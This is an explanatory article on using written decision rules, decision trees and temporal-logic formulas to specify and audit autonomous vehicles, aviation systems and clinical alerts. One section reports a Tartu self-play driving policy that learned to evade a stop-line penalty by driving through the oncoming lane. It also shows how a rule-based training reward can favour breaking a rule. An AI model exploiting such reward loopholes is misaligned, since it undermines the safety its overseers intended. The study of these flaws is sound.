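# Explicit decision rules as auditable specifications for autonomous systems

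## What a written rule can do in a safety argument

An explicit decision rule is a written statement of the form "if this holds, do that". Programmers have always built software from such rules. The rules have found a second use in auditing autonomous systems, which select and carry out actions without a person approving each one, such as a driverless taxi or an insulin pump that sets its own dose. Many of these systems now run on neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data, and nobody can read a neural network the way an engineer reads a program. Regulators and engineers therefore want to know when an auditor can check a readable page of rules instead, and how closely those rules match what the machine does.

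An autonomous system's policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. Every such system has a policy, even if nobody has written it down. One way to write it down is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. Each path from top to bottom is one if-then rule. Another is a rule set, a collection of if-then rules with an order or priority for cases where several apply. The conditions in both are predicates, statements such as "the bus has its stop arm out" that are true or false in a given situation.

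A specification states what the system ought to do, precisely enough that someone can judge whether the system meets it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) notes that for cars and aircraft much of this already exists as traffic law and the rules of the air, though in prose meant for human readers. The same decision tree can be a policy or a specification, so a reader can easily mistake a statement of what the car should do for a report of what it does.

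A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a safety case as having a top-level claim, the reasoning steps that support it, the evidence, and the assumptions, all stated explicitly. In one of its examples, a component detects workers with an infrared camera. The claim that it detects every worker holds only if body heat shows through their clothing, so the assumption becomes a restriction on what they can wear. In an audit, an independent person checks such claims, assumptions and evidence. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can read every document a safety standard requires without seeing the argument for why those documents together show that the system is safe. A safety case includes that argument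 in writing, and a written rule can appear in it as a claim, as evidence or as an assumption.

### Tracing code to requirements

Makers of conventional safety software rely heavily on tracing requirements to code. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) shows how simple the practice is. A requirement has an identifier, such as REQ_123, which an engineer types in a comment above the function that implements the requirement. If a requirement is too general to implement directly, engineers first break it into low-level requirements that a programmer can implement without further information.

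The comment is useful because somebody had to look for a justification and because gaps show up in both directions, though it proves nothing by itself. A requirement with no code behind it was probably forgotten, while code with no requirement may be useless or may do something nobody wanted. NASA's *SWE-052*, the agency's rule on two-way tracing, calls an element with no requirement an "orphan" and says the project team and its assurance staff should decide whether it is necessary and, if so, write the missing requirement.

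The code of a neural network that drives a car is a short sequence of multiplications and additions. The network's behaviour is determined by its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted, and no engineer can point to the weights that make the car stop for school buses. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines DO-178C, the basic standard for aviation software, and concludes that the standard's traceability objectives are "not achievable" for a trained model.

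Code coverage is little more useful for neural networks. In ordinary software, auditors use it to find statements and branches that the tests never reached, which may contain unintended functions. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

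Dmitriev and colleagues also found that a network can still satisfy DO-178C at Level D, the second-lowest of its five levels, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there. For more critical functions, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the requirements to the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings instead. For example, an engineer might divide "urban driving" into roundabouts, one-way streets and so on, and trace each training picture to one of these. EASA (2026), the European aviation safety regulator, likewise holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. EUROCAE, which writes European avionics standards, lists a machine-learning standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An auditor can use traces to data to find out where a behaviour came from, but not what the behaviour is.

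Aravantinos and Diehl also point out that engineers turn to neural networks when nobody has managed to break a requirement into smaller ones, since otherwise a programmer could have written the code. Recognising a school bus in a camera image is one such problem. A decision tree suits problems that can be broken down, such as deciding what the car should do once it has recognised the bus.

### A tree for a stopped school bus

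Here is a small one.

```
Is a school bus stopped ahead on this road?
  no  -> drive normally
  yes -> Are its red lights flashing?
           yes -> stop, or stay stopped
           no  -> Is its stop arm out?
                    yes -> stop, or stay stopped
                    no  -> drive normally
```

The software runs through the tree many times a second. The tree has no explicit rule for waiting, but the car waits because either signal alone is enough to hold it on each pass. It may leave only once both signals have ended. Three predicates give eight possible situations, three of which require a stop, and a reader can check all eight by hand in a minute.

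An auditor has three questions about this tree. Is the rule right? Does the system follow it? Can a person check both?

The tree already has trouble with the first. The closest statute is the North Carolina General Assembly's *Motor vehicles to stop for properly marked and designated school buses*. Like the tree, it requires drivers to stop for the stop arm or the flashing lights, but they must then wait until the arm is in, the lights are off and the bus has started to move. The tree lets the car leave too early. Adding another test on the current camera view cannot fix this, because a stationary bus with its lights off looks the same to a driver who has just arrived, and may pass, as to one who stopped for the flashing lights a moment ago and must still wait. The tree needs a predicate that records what the car has already done, such as "this car has stopped for this bus".

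The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* has a different release condition. A driver may go when any one of three things happens, which are that the bus moves, the bus driver signals, or the visual signal ends. The tree is therefore too strict for Texas, because it keeps the car stopped even when the bus driver signals it to go. The tree also has no test for divided roads, although both states exempt drivers on the far side of one and define such roads differently. On a road with two lanes each way and a centre lane for left turns, an oncoming driver need not stop in North Carolina but must stop in Texas, where a left-turn lane alone does not separate the roadways.

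Agreement with the statute would not prove safety either. Adler and Klaes warn that a safety function can act exactly as specified and still be unsafe because the specification's writers did not foresee some situation.

The second question is whether the model represents the real machine. Sogokon and colleagues observe that a formal check of an autonomous aircraft against the rules of the air depends on both a correct translation of the rules and a mathematical model that is faithful to the real aircraft. If the model doesn't match the aircraft, the check can't establish that the aircraft follows the rules, even if the translation is perfect.

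An auditor can check the tree against the statute with little more than careful reading, but checking that the car follows the tree requires records of the predicates as well as the actions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored differs from one that speeds because its software selected speeding as the best way to avoid a crash. Similarly, if a log shows only that a car passed a school bus, an auditor cannot tell whether the rule or the camera needs fixing.

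### Five uses of the same tree

How far the tree can differ from the car's behaviour depends on what engineers do with it.

A decision tree can be the car's controller, either as the whole policy or as the part that deals with school buses. This gives the closest available match between the written rule and the car's behavior. The car can still break the rule if a predicate is wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a loading bus, then passed it after a remote agent answered "No" to a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Another rule may also take priority. In the software behind Waymo's school bus recall, a feature for not impeding priority vehicles could override staying stopped, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety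 Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Engineers can instead extract the tree from a network by training the tree to imitate it. The network still controls the car. This surrogate tree misdescribes the network wherever the two disagree, and fidelity, the usual measure of agreement, is an average over the tested situations. If one situation in a thousand involves a stopped school bus, a tree that agrees with the network 99.9% of the time may be wrong in every one of those situations.

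When the tree is used as a limit at run time, it sits inside a shield, which blocks or replaces any network action that would break the rule. The shield depends on the same predicates as a controller would, and it can also act too late. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour needs about 17 metres to stop under hard braking, so a shield that first detects the stop arm at ten metres cannot prevent a violation. The network still controls whatever the rule doesn't cover.

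The tree can also be used as a test. Testers run the car past school buses, in a simulator or on a road, and count how often its behaviour matches the tree. The tree has no influence on the car here, so the two can differ in any situation the testers did not try. The count will also mislead if the test defines "stopped" or "passed" differently from the law.

Finally, developers can use the rule only during training, rewarding the network when its actions follow the rule and penalising it when they don't. The finished network contains no copy of the tree and does not check its actions against one. It will break the rule wherever training included too few examples, rewarded another action more, or let violations escape the penalty.

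### Rules as a training target

A training target gives no guarantee, and the arithmetic of a reward shows why. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, began with a model that takes in a camera image and a navigation instruction and puts out throttle and steering. They first trained it to copy expert driving. Then they had it generate several candidate actions for each scene and scored every candidate against three checks drawn from the UK Highway Code, on speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users:

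R = (sum of rule scores) / n + 0.05 × (rules kept) / n − d²

Here n is the number of rules that apply in the scene, each rule scores +1 if the candidate keeps it and −1 if not, and d is the distance between the candidate and the expert's action. Breaking one rule therefore lowers the score by 2.05 / n. The drop is 2.05 when only one rule applies but 0.68 when all three do, and a candidate can make up that much by staying close to the expert, so the reward sometimes favours breaking a rule. In an extreme case, the expert had the throttle fully open. A candidate that copies the expert exactly and breaks one of the three rules scores about 0.37, while one that keeps all three by closing the throttle, with the same steering, scores 0.05.

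The training raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%, which removed about two thirds of the violations, and Dagda and colleagues observed no failures on the check for vulnerable road users. These figures come from recorded simulator data, and the trained model did not drive a route. Instead, a simple motion model projected each action a short way ahead. A separate vision-language model supplied the predicates for both training and evaluation. If that model misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the rule about pedestrians does not apply, and the evaluation records no violation.

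*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) combines a conventional motion planner with a learned critic, a network that estimates future reward. The reward is rule robustness, which measures how comfortably a manoeuvre keeps a rule or how badly it breaks one. The planner uses the critic's output as its cost when choosing a trajectory, so the learned part does not control the vehicle directly. On recorded German motorway traffic, the method could predict and prevent violations beyond the planner's own time horizon. This design makes the planner easier for an auditor to read, but the planner can still choose a trajectory that breaks a rule, because breaking it only adds to the cost.

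A test is much more useful if it does not share its rule with the training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty whenever any part of the car overlapped a red stop line. They then ran the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own definition of running a red light, and inspected 110 violations by one policy. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the intersection. CARLA counts that as an offence and the training penalty did not, though both rules are reasonable versions of "do not run a red light".

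The other 16% were worse. On the training map, each stop line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, and the policy had learned that it could drive around the line through the oncoming lane without penalty.

Gigaflow was an earlier system whose developers, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, modelled the traffic lights and the penalty in much the same way. Yet on one set of CARLA routes it scored 0.01 for red-light violations, while the Tartu policy scored 2.20. Gigaflow had a network about ten times larger and had trained on CARLA-style maps, and either might explain the gap. An auditor who read only the two penalties could not have told which system ran more red lights.

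## Writing traffic law and clinical guidance as checkable rules

Anyone who turns a sentence of law into code has to choose what it means, as the two red-light rules in the Tartu experiment showed. An auditor needs to see those choices, so people other than programmers must be able to read the code. In the early 1990s, aviation engineers found out how hard this is to achieve when they wrote the requirements for TCAS II, a device that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

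### The TCAS II tables

The existing description of TCAS II was about 300 pages of pseudocode, with some parts only in English. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing proper requirements in English, while a group at the University of California, Irvine, tried writing a formal specification as an experiment. The committee later abandoned its own draft and adopted the group's specification. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) and their 1994 journal article of the same title describe how the group developed it.

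The group first wrote the conditions in predicate calculus, the standard notation of mathematical logic. Its reviewers included pilots, airline representatives and equipment makers, and they told the group to come up with something else. While doing so, the group found logical errors in its own formulas that nobody had noticed. Putting English phrases in place of the symbols helped little, because the logic was as tangled as before. The third attempt was a table. Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, explain the format with an invented low-altitude alarm, which has a condition like this:

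| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is in the "low" layer | T | T | T |
| Its altitude is below 1,000 | T | · | · |
| Its altitude is below 1,500 | · | T | · |
| Its previous altitude was below 1,500 | · | T | · |
| It left the "middle" layer at least 5 time units ago | · | · | T |

The whole condition holds if at least one numbered column matches. In each column, T means the row must be true, F means it must be false, and a dot means it doesn't matter.

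After a ten-minute tutorial, aviation experts with little or no knowledge of software quickly found errors in the group's first version. The dots also exposed omissions, because an expert had to consider whether each row marked with one really made no difference. A missing condition is easier to overlook in a sentence than in a table, where somebody must account for each cell.

Readers did not catch every error. *Deterministic transitions*, a set of slides from the University of Washington, reports a conflict in an earlier version of the specification. The same conditions allowed the device to go from sensitivity level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. The sensitivity level controls the size of the protected airspace around the aircraft. Heimdahl and Leveson had already found this conflict by other methods. A reader who checks rules one at a time may miss such a conflict, because each rule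 can look correct on its own.

Leveson and colleagues also write that the pseudocode contained the basic information but "the intent was missing", so they could not always tell whether a detail was a requirement or an accident of programming. They first built a simple model, then had to complicate it to match errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode, because regulators had certified the equipment in service against that pseudocode. They concluded that engineers must record the reason for each decision along with the decision.

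### From a sentence to a formula

Road traffic law is harder to translate because it was never meant for machines. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) formalizes rules from the German road traffic regulations (StVO) for roads with separate carriageways. Under section 4(1), one of the rules it covers, a driver behind another vehicle "must, as a rule, keep a sufficient distance" to be able to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

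Their method begins by splitting the sentence into a premise and a conclusion. Here the premise is that another vehicle is ahead, and the conclusion is that the distance is sufficient. Next they look for exceptions elsewhere in the law and add "and this exception does not apply" to the premise for each one. Finally they break both halves down into predicates that a computer can evaluate from the positions and speeds of the vehicles. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking a language model's driving decisions, gives the finished rule:

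```
G ( precedes(other, ego) -> keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) )
```

"Ego" is the usual name for the automated vehicle, G ("globally") means "always", and the arrow means "if ... then". The formula is written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, which also has operators for "next", "eventually" and "until". Traffic rules mostly need "always", as *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) points out, while descriptions of dangerous situations mostly need "eventually" and "until".

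Some traffic rules need "until" as well. The school bus tree could not express North Carolina's duty to keep waiting, but temporal logic can:

```
G ( stopped_for_bus -> ( stay_stopped  U  (arm_in and lights_off and bus_moving) ) )
```

U means "until". For Texas, a translator would replace the bracket on the right with "bus moving or bus driver signals or visual signal ended". Standard "until" also requires the release condition to come true eventually, so if the bus breaks down with its arm out, the formula is false even though the car has waited correctly. A weaker form of "until" drops that requirement, so a lawyer reviewing the formula would have to know which form the engineer used.

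Following earlier work by Rizaldi and others, Esterle and colleagues distinguish codification, which translates a legal sentence into logic, from concretisation, which gives each predicate an exact meaning. Codifying the distance rule takes one line, but concretising it requires deciding whether a car halfway into the lane already "precedes" the ego vehicle and how many metres are sufficient. Codification alone changes the law here, because the formula always applies, while the German rule applies only "as a rule", which leaves room for departures.

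A rule should mean the same thing in the system as it does in law. No calculation can establish that it does, so a lawyer and an engineer have to compare the two meanings. Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center call this the congruence problem, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023).

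This work is slow, so researchers have usually formalised only small parts of the law. The British Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that formalised three passages, on head-on approaches, turns near an aerodrome and permission to taxi. They considered it impractical to formalise the rest.

### How many metres are sufficient

The best-known answer to the distance question comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Its minimum gap between two cars in the same lane is

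d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react and, at worst, accelerates at rate a during that time. It travels the distance given by the first two terms and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking its makers promise in this situation. The gap must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances.

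Take two cars at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m before it starts to brake, by which time it is moving at 21.5 m/s, and it needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is therefore 43.2 m. Other values for the reaction time and the rear car's braking give very different answers at the same speed:

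| Reaction time ρ | Rear car brakes at (b_min) | Front car brakes at (b_max) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62.6 m |

Four manufacturers could each use a different one of these four rows and all truthfully say that their cars keep the RSS distance. Safety depends mostly on the parameters, so an auditor needs to check their values as well as the formula. Setting b_min requires an assumption about the car's own brakes and tyres, and setting b_max requires one about those of other cars. Esterle and colleagues note that the law does not clearly define maximum braking and that it may change with the road surface. On an icy road where the rear car cannot brake at 4 m/s², it can keep the required 43.2 m and still hit the car in front.

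The required distance also depends on the formula. The one in *SanDRA* assumes that the rear car holds its speed while it reacts, and it gives 35 m with the values in the first row. Rizaldi and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a safe-distance predicate was correct. Such a proof shows that the distance follows from the assumptions about braking and reaction, but an engineer still has to measure whether a particular car meets them.

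A translator could also use two thresholds to keep some of the flexibility that "as a rule" allows in the German law. For instance, a gap above 43.2 m might count as certain compliance and one below 14.3 m as a certain violation, with a person judging the cases in between. This would suit an audit after the event, but a controller needs a single threshold.

### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicts

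Physics supplies an equation for safe distance, but not for the "reasonable care" that drivers must also exercise. RSS replaces that phrase with five rules, which Sogokon and colleagues list: a car should not hit another from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as given by others rather than taken, should be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. The formula above makes the first rule exact. Critics have objected that RSS focuses on keeping the automated car from causing accidents, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether.

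McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, explain why the rules for drivers are vague. Over the past century, legislators wrote one set of rules for people who make cars and another for people who drive them. A rule about the design of brakes is technical and exact, and it doesn't need to cover when a driver should brake. The rules on when to brake are vague because they have to cover situations that nobody foresaw, and they rely on the driver's knowledge of the world. An automated car is a manufactured product that has to obey the drivers' rules, so its makers have to translate those rules, which are the hardest to make exact.

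Some of those rules also make little sense for a machine. Rule 161 of the UK Highway Code advises drivers to use their mirrors effectively throughout the journey. People need mirrors because their eyes face forwards, but a car with a rear sensor may not. McLachlan and colleagues also discuss the driver's duty to see that children wear seat belts. The car could refuse to move until the belts are fastened, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger. Only a legislature can decide this, so anyone who writes one of these options into a formula without flagging the choice is in effect making law.

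Courts sometimes supply a number that the law leaves out. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle's, and German courts have put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. This is a sensible stopgap, but a reader of the finished formula can't tell that the courts set the figure only for trucks and the three researchers extended it to cars. The TCAS II group had the same problem with its pseudocode. In both cases, the remedy is to write the source of each number beside it.

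Exceptions make the formulas longer and bring in more vague terms. German drivers must overtake on the left. However, traffic on the right may go faster when traffic is dense, within built-up areas except on motorways, and in acceleration lanes, and further exceptions cover lanes that leave the main carriageway. A simplified version with the first three exceptions is:

```
G ( not dense_traffic
    and not (built_up_area and not motorway)
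    and not in_acceleration_lane
    -> not passing_on_the_right )
```

The law gives no figure for dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues count traffic as dense when at least a certain number of vehicles are within a certain radius of the car, and someone has to choose both values. A lower number or a larger radius makes the exception for dense traffic apply more often, so a car can pass on the right in more situations without breaking the written rule. The regulations don't define overtaking either. Rizaldi and colleagues took it to mean changing lane, passing and returning. Courts have held that passing alone is enough, and Esterle and colleagues follow the courts.

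Two rules can also contradict each other. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. When a lane ends, the zipper rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in, one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO does not make the zipper rule an exception to the right of way, so a literal translation requires a car to do two incompatible things when both rules apply. They suggest that lawmakers clarify this in a future revision. Human drivers resolve the conflict by looking at each other, and they often share the blame when they crash.

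### Ranking the rules

Engineers cannot wait for the law to remove every conflict, and some conflicts arise from situations on the road. If a broken-down car blocks the lane and the only way past is over the lane boundary, the automated car must either break the rule about keeping to its lane or stay where it is.

One solution is to give each rule a weight and choose the path with the lowest total penalty. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that good weights vary greatly between situations and that people easily misread them. Weights also allow the kind of trade seen in the Highway Code training reward, where an action could make up for a broken rule by staying close to the expert's action.

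Halder and colleagues rank the rules instead. The planner first finds the paths that violate the top rule least, then picks from those the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. In their example with the broken-down car, the path that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return. A path that causes a collision ranks last, however well it does on everything else.

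A planner has to measure how badly a path breaks each rule, as well as check whether it does. Halder and colleagues therefore use signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that works with measured quantities and can give each rule a robustness score. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels, write the levels in binary and join them into a single number, with the highest-priority rule first. An ordinary optimiser can then search for the path with the smallest number.

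For example, suppose a path is scored on three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, return to the lane and make progress. Each rule gets two binary digits, and the lowest score wins. A path that makes full progress but returns late might score 00 01 00, or 4. It would lose to one that returns on time but makes very little progress, which might score 00 00 11, or 3. Any collision scores at least 01 00 00, or 16, while the other two rules total at most 15.

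The rounding affects which path the planner chooses. With exact scores, a path that was a millimetre better on the top rule would beat every other path, whatever the lower rules required. With very coarse levels, the planner would treat two paths as equal on the top rule even when one was noticeably more dangerous. An auditor therefore has to check the levels as well as the ranking of the rules.

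Some designers leave certain rules unranked. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, so that avoiding a collision, for example, comes before staying in the centre of the lane. A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules, and leaving a pair unranked is honest when nobody has decided which matters more. But Halder and colleagues note that the planner may then have several paths and no basis for choosing among them.

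A decision tree can also contain a ranking, because the questions near the top come first. In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Nguyen and others turn the Vietnamese law of wills into such a tree. Only a natural person can make a will under that law, so if whoever is making the will isn't one, the questions about age don't arise. Nguyen and others suggest that if nobody can find a logical order for the questions, the law may contain a contradiction.

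### A drug rule as a program

Medical guidance goes through the same steps. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration revised its advice on metformin, a common diabetes drug that the kidneys remove from the body. The advice depends on eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test. Doctors must not prescribe metformin to patients whose eGFR is below 30, and the agency recommends against starting it in patients whose eGFR is between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already taking metformin falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.

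Arden Syntax, a format that the health standards body HL7 maintains, stores a rule like this as a small program called a Medical Logic Module. Here is the first part of the advice in simplified form:

```
evoke:   a new eGFR result arrives
data:    egfr = latest result;  on_metformin = active prescription
logic:   if on_metformin and egfr < 30 then conclude true
action:  alert the prescriber
```

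The agency has supplied the threshold, so most of the difficulty is in defining the predicates. Arden Syntax does not standardise the query that fetches a hospital's data, which is written inside curly braces, so two hospitals can run the same logic on different data. For example, one might count a prescription from an outside clinic as active and the other might not.

Clinical Quality Language, a newer HL7 standard, lets rule writers express the logic against a shared data model and identify drugs and diagnoses by lists of codes called value sets. This makes a rule easier to move between hospitals, but an auditor also has to read the lists. If the list for metformin leaves out tablets that combine it with another drug, a rule triggered by metformin will not fire for patients who take those tablets.

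The advice about patients whose eGFR falls below 45 can't be turned into a complete rule in the same way. A program can detect the fall, but the guidance then requires a doctor's judgement, so the program can only prompt the doctor. For a system to prescribe by itself, someone would have to write a rule to replace that judgement. The rules also need priorities. If a second module recommended metformin for type 2 diabetes, a patient with diabetes and an eGFR of 28 could trigger both that recommendation and the kidney rule, unless the kidney rule took priority.

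### Translation by language models

Because experts translate rules slowly, researchers have tried using large language models instead. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language of facts and if-then rules. All 20 came from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line. The model received a list of 60 existing predicates and could invent more. The researchers judged each translation by hand and counted it as correct only if it ran and was faithful to the original.

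They compared three methods. With 19 worked examples and the rule in ordinary English, the model translated 12 of the 20 correctly. When they first rewrote the rules in a restricted and more logical form of English, it got 11 right. For the third method, they gave no examples and prompted the model to identify who does what under which conditions, describe the scene with the facts that the rule leaves unstated, write the logic and explain the result. It got 15 right.

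The four-stage prompt's lead over the ordinary-English method is less certain than the percentages make it look. The prompt got four rules right that the other method got wrong and one wrong that the other got right, a split that chance could easily produce. It does seem to help with unstated facts, though, and a reviewer can check the scene description against the law without reading any Prolog.

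The ordinary-English method mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, because none of them represented the link between the narrow lane and the ban. The four-stage prompt also failed on a rule with an explicit number, the ban on stopping less than three metres from the line.

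Zin and colleagues also describe problems that an accuracy score would not show. The model often turned a vague phrase into a predicate such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without specifying what distance is safe. This is faithful to the law, but a car cannot use it without something like the RSS formula and its parameters. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a plain prohibition. The model captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

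*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could identify where each of 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law applies. The model had to choose the labels that fitted each provision from a set of 227, such as "T-intersection". Without help, it found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it chose were correct. It tended to choose labels based on what usually occurs together, so a provision that mentioned traffic lights was labelled as applying to an intersection even if the text did not refer to one.

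Jian and colleagues then trained a short string of numbers for each label, which is fed into the model with the text and helps it recognise that label. The model still found 95% of the correct labels, and now 76% of the labels it chose were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best competing method.

They also had the model write out what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features, and compared its text with human-written requirements. Word-overlap scores were 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, against 0.23 and 0.15 for the same model without help. These scores are hard to use in a safety argument because nearly all the words would still match if the model wrote 80 km/h where the legal limit is 30. The output is also ordinary text, so someone would still have to turn it into formulas.

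GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B are far behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer logical mistakes. But a better model still can't find a threshold that the legislature never wrote. It can propose one, which a person with the authority to set it then has to accept.

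## Using the rules themselves as the controller

Once the thresholds and priorities are set, the simplest way to use a set of rules is to run it as the controller. An auditor who reads the rules is then reading the decision logic itself and only has to confirm that the vehicle runs the same version. The rules can come from experts, a training algorithm or a language model.

### Rules that experts write

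A prototype at Columbia University shows how short a complete controller can be. Turkcan (2026), in *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed*, describes a camera on a pole that warns pedestrians of approaching cyclists with a light and a bell. Slightly simplified, its logic is:

```
Is a pedestrian present?
  no  -> idle
  yes -> Was a cyclist detected in the last N frames?
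           no  -> safe
           yes -> Is there a cyclist and a pedestrian who
                    - are between d_min and d_max apart,
                    - are closer together than k frames ago, and
                    - has the cyclist moved more than m since then?
                      yes -> alert (red light and bell)
                      no  -> warning (orange light)
```

The rule has five numeric parameters. An optimiser tried combinations of values on 24 scripted encounters and selected N = 58 frames (1.9 seconds), d_min = 1.9 metres, d_max = 24.8 metres, k = 2 frames and m = 0.147 metres.

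The camera takes 30 frames a second, so a cyclist who moves 0.147 metres in two frames is travelling at 2.2 metres a second, or about 8 km/h. Apart from measurement noise, a slower cyclist never sets off the bell. Turkcan included the threshold to filter out cyclists who are stationary or nearly so, but 8 km/h is a jogging pace. The city may decide this is acceptable. A reader can calculate the cut-off from these numbers, whereas if a neural network had learned it, someone would have had to find it in testing.

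Written rules are also easy to compare. A rule that gave an alert whenever a cyclist was within ten metres caught only 58% of the dangerous moments in which a warning could still help, and it gave false alerts in 30% of the safe ones. The chosen rule caught 93.3% and gave false alerts in 7.7%. These figures probably overstate the chosen rule's performance, because the optimiser tuned it on the same 24 encounters. The rule also failed in one encounter, in which a cyclist rode straight and then swerved towards a pedestrian. The alert came at the moment of closest approach, which left no time to react. Anyone who objects to the rule can add an encounter and run the tests again without access to the camera software.

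*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, the best-known expert-written driving planner in recent research. The planner generates 15 candidate trajectories with different target speeds, using a standard formula for following the car ahead. It predicts where other road users will be over the next four seconds by assuming they keep their current velocity. It then scores each candidate on traffic rules, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark study, points out that PDM-Closed is designed without the ability to change lanes and therefore tends to be too cautious.

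An auditor can read every line of PDM-Closed and find limits such as this one. But unlike a decision tree, the code does not list which action goes with which situation, so the auditor has to run the scoring to find out what the car will do in a given scene.

### Trees that come from training

Training a neural network means slightly adjusting its weights in whichever direction raises the reward. This works badly on a decision tree because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect and only occasionally flips an action. Researchers have therefore tended to train a smoother model and convert it to a tree afterwards, but the tree may behave differently from the policy they trained.

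SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), avoids the conversion. It applies ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) directly to a tree in which each test compares one input with one threshold. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable policies on standard control tasks and earned much higher rewards than other tree methods on several of them. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) presents a method for finding trees by reasoning about whole sets of candidates, for decision problems that already have a mathematical model. Engineers can also copy a tree from a trained network and use the tree as the controller.

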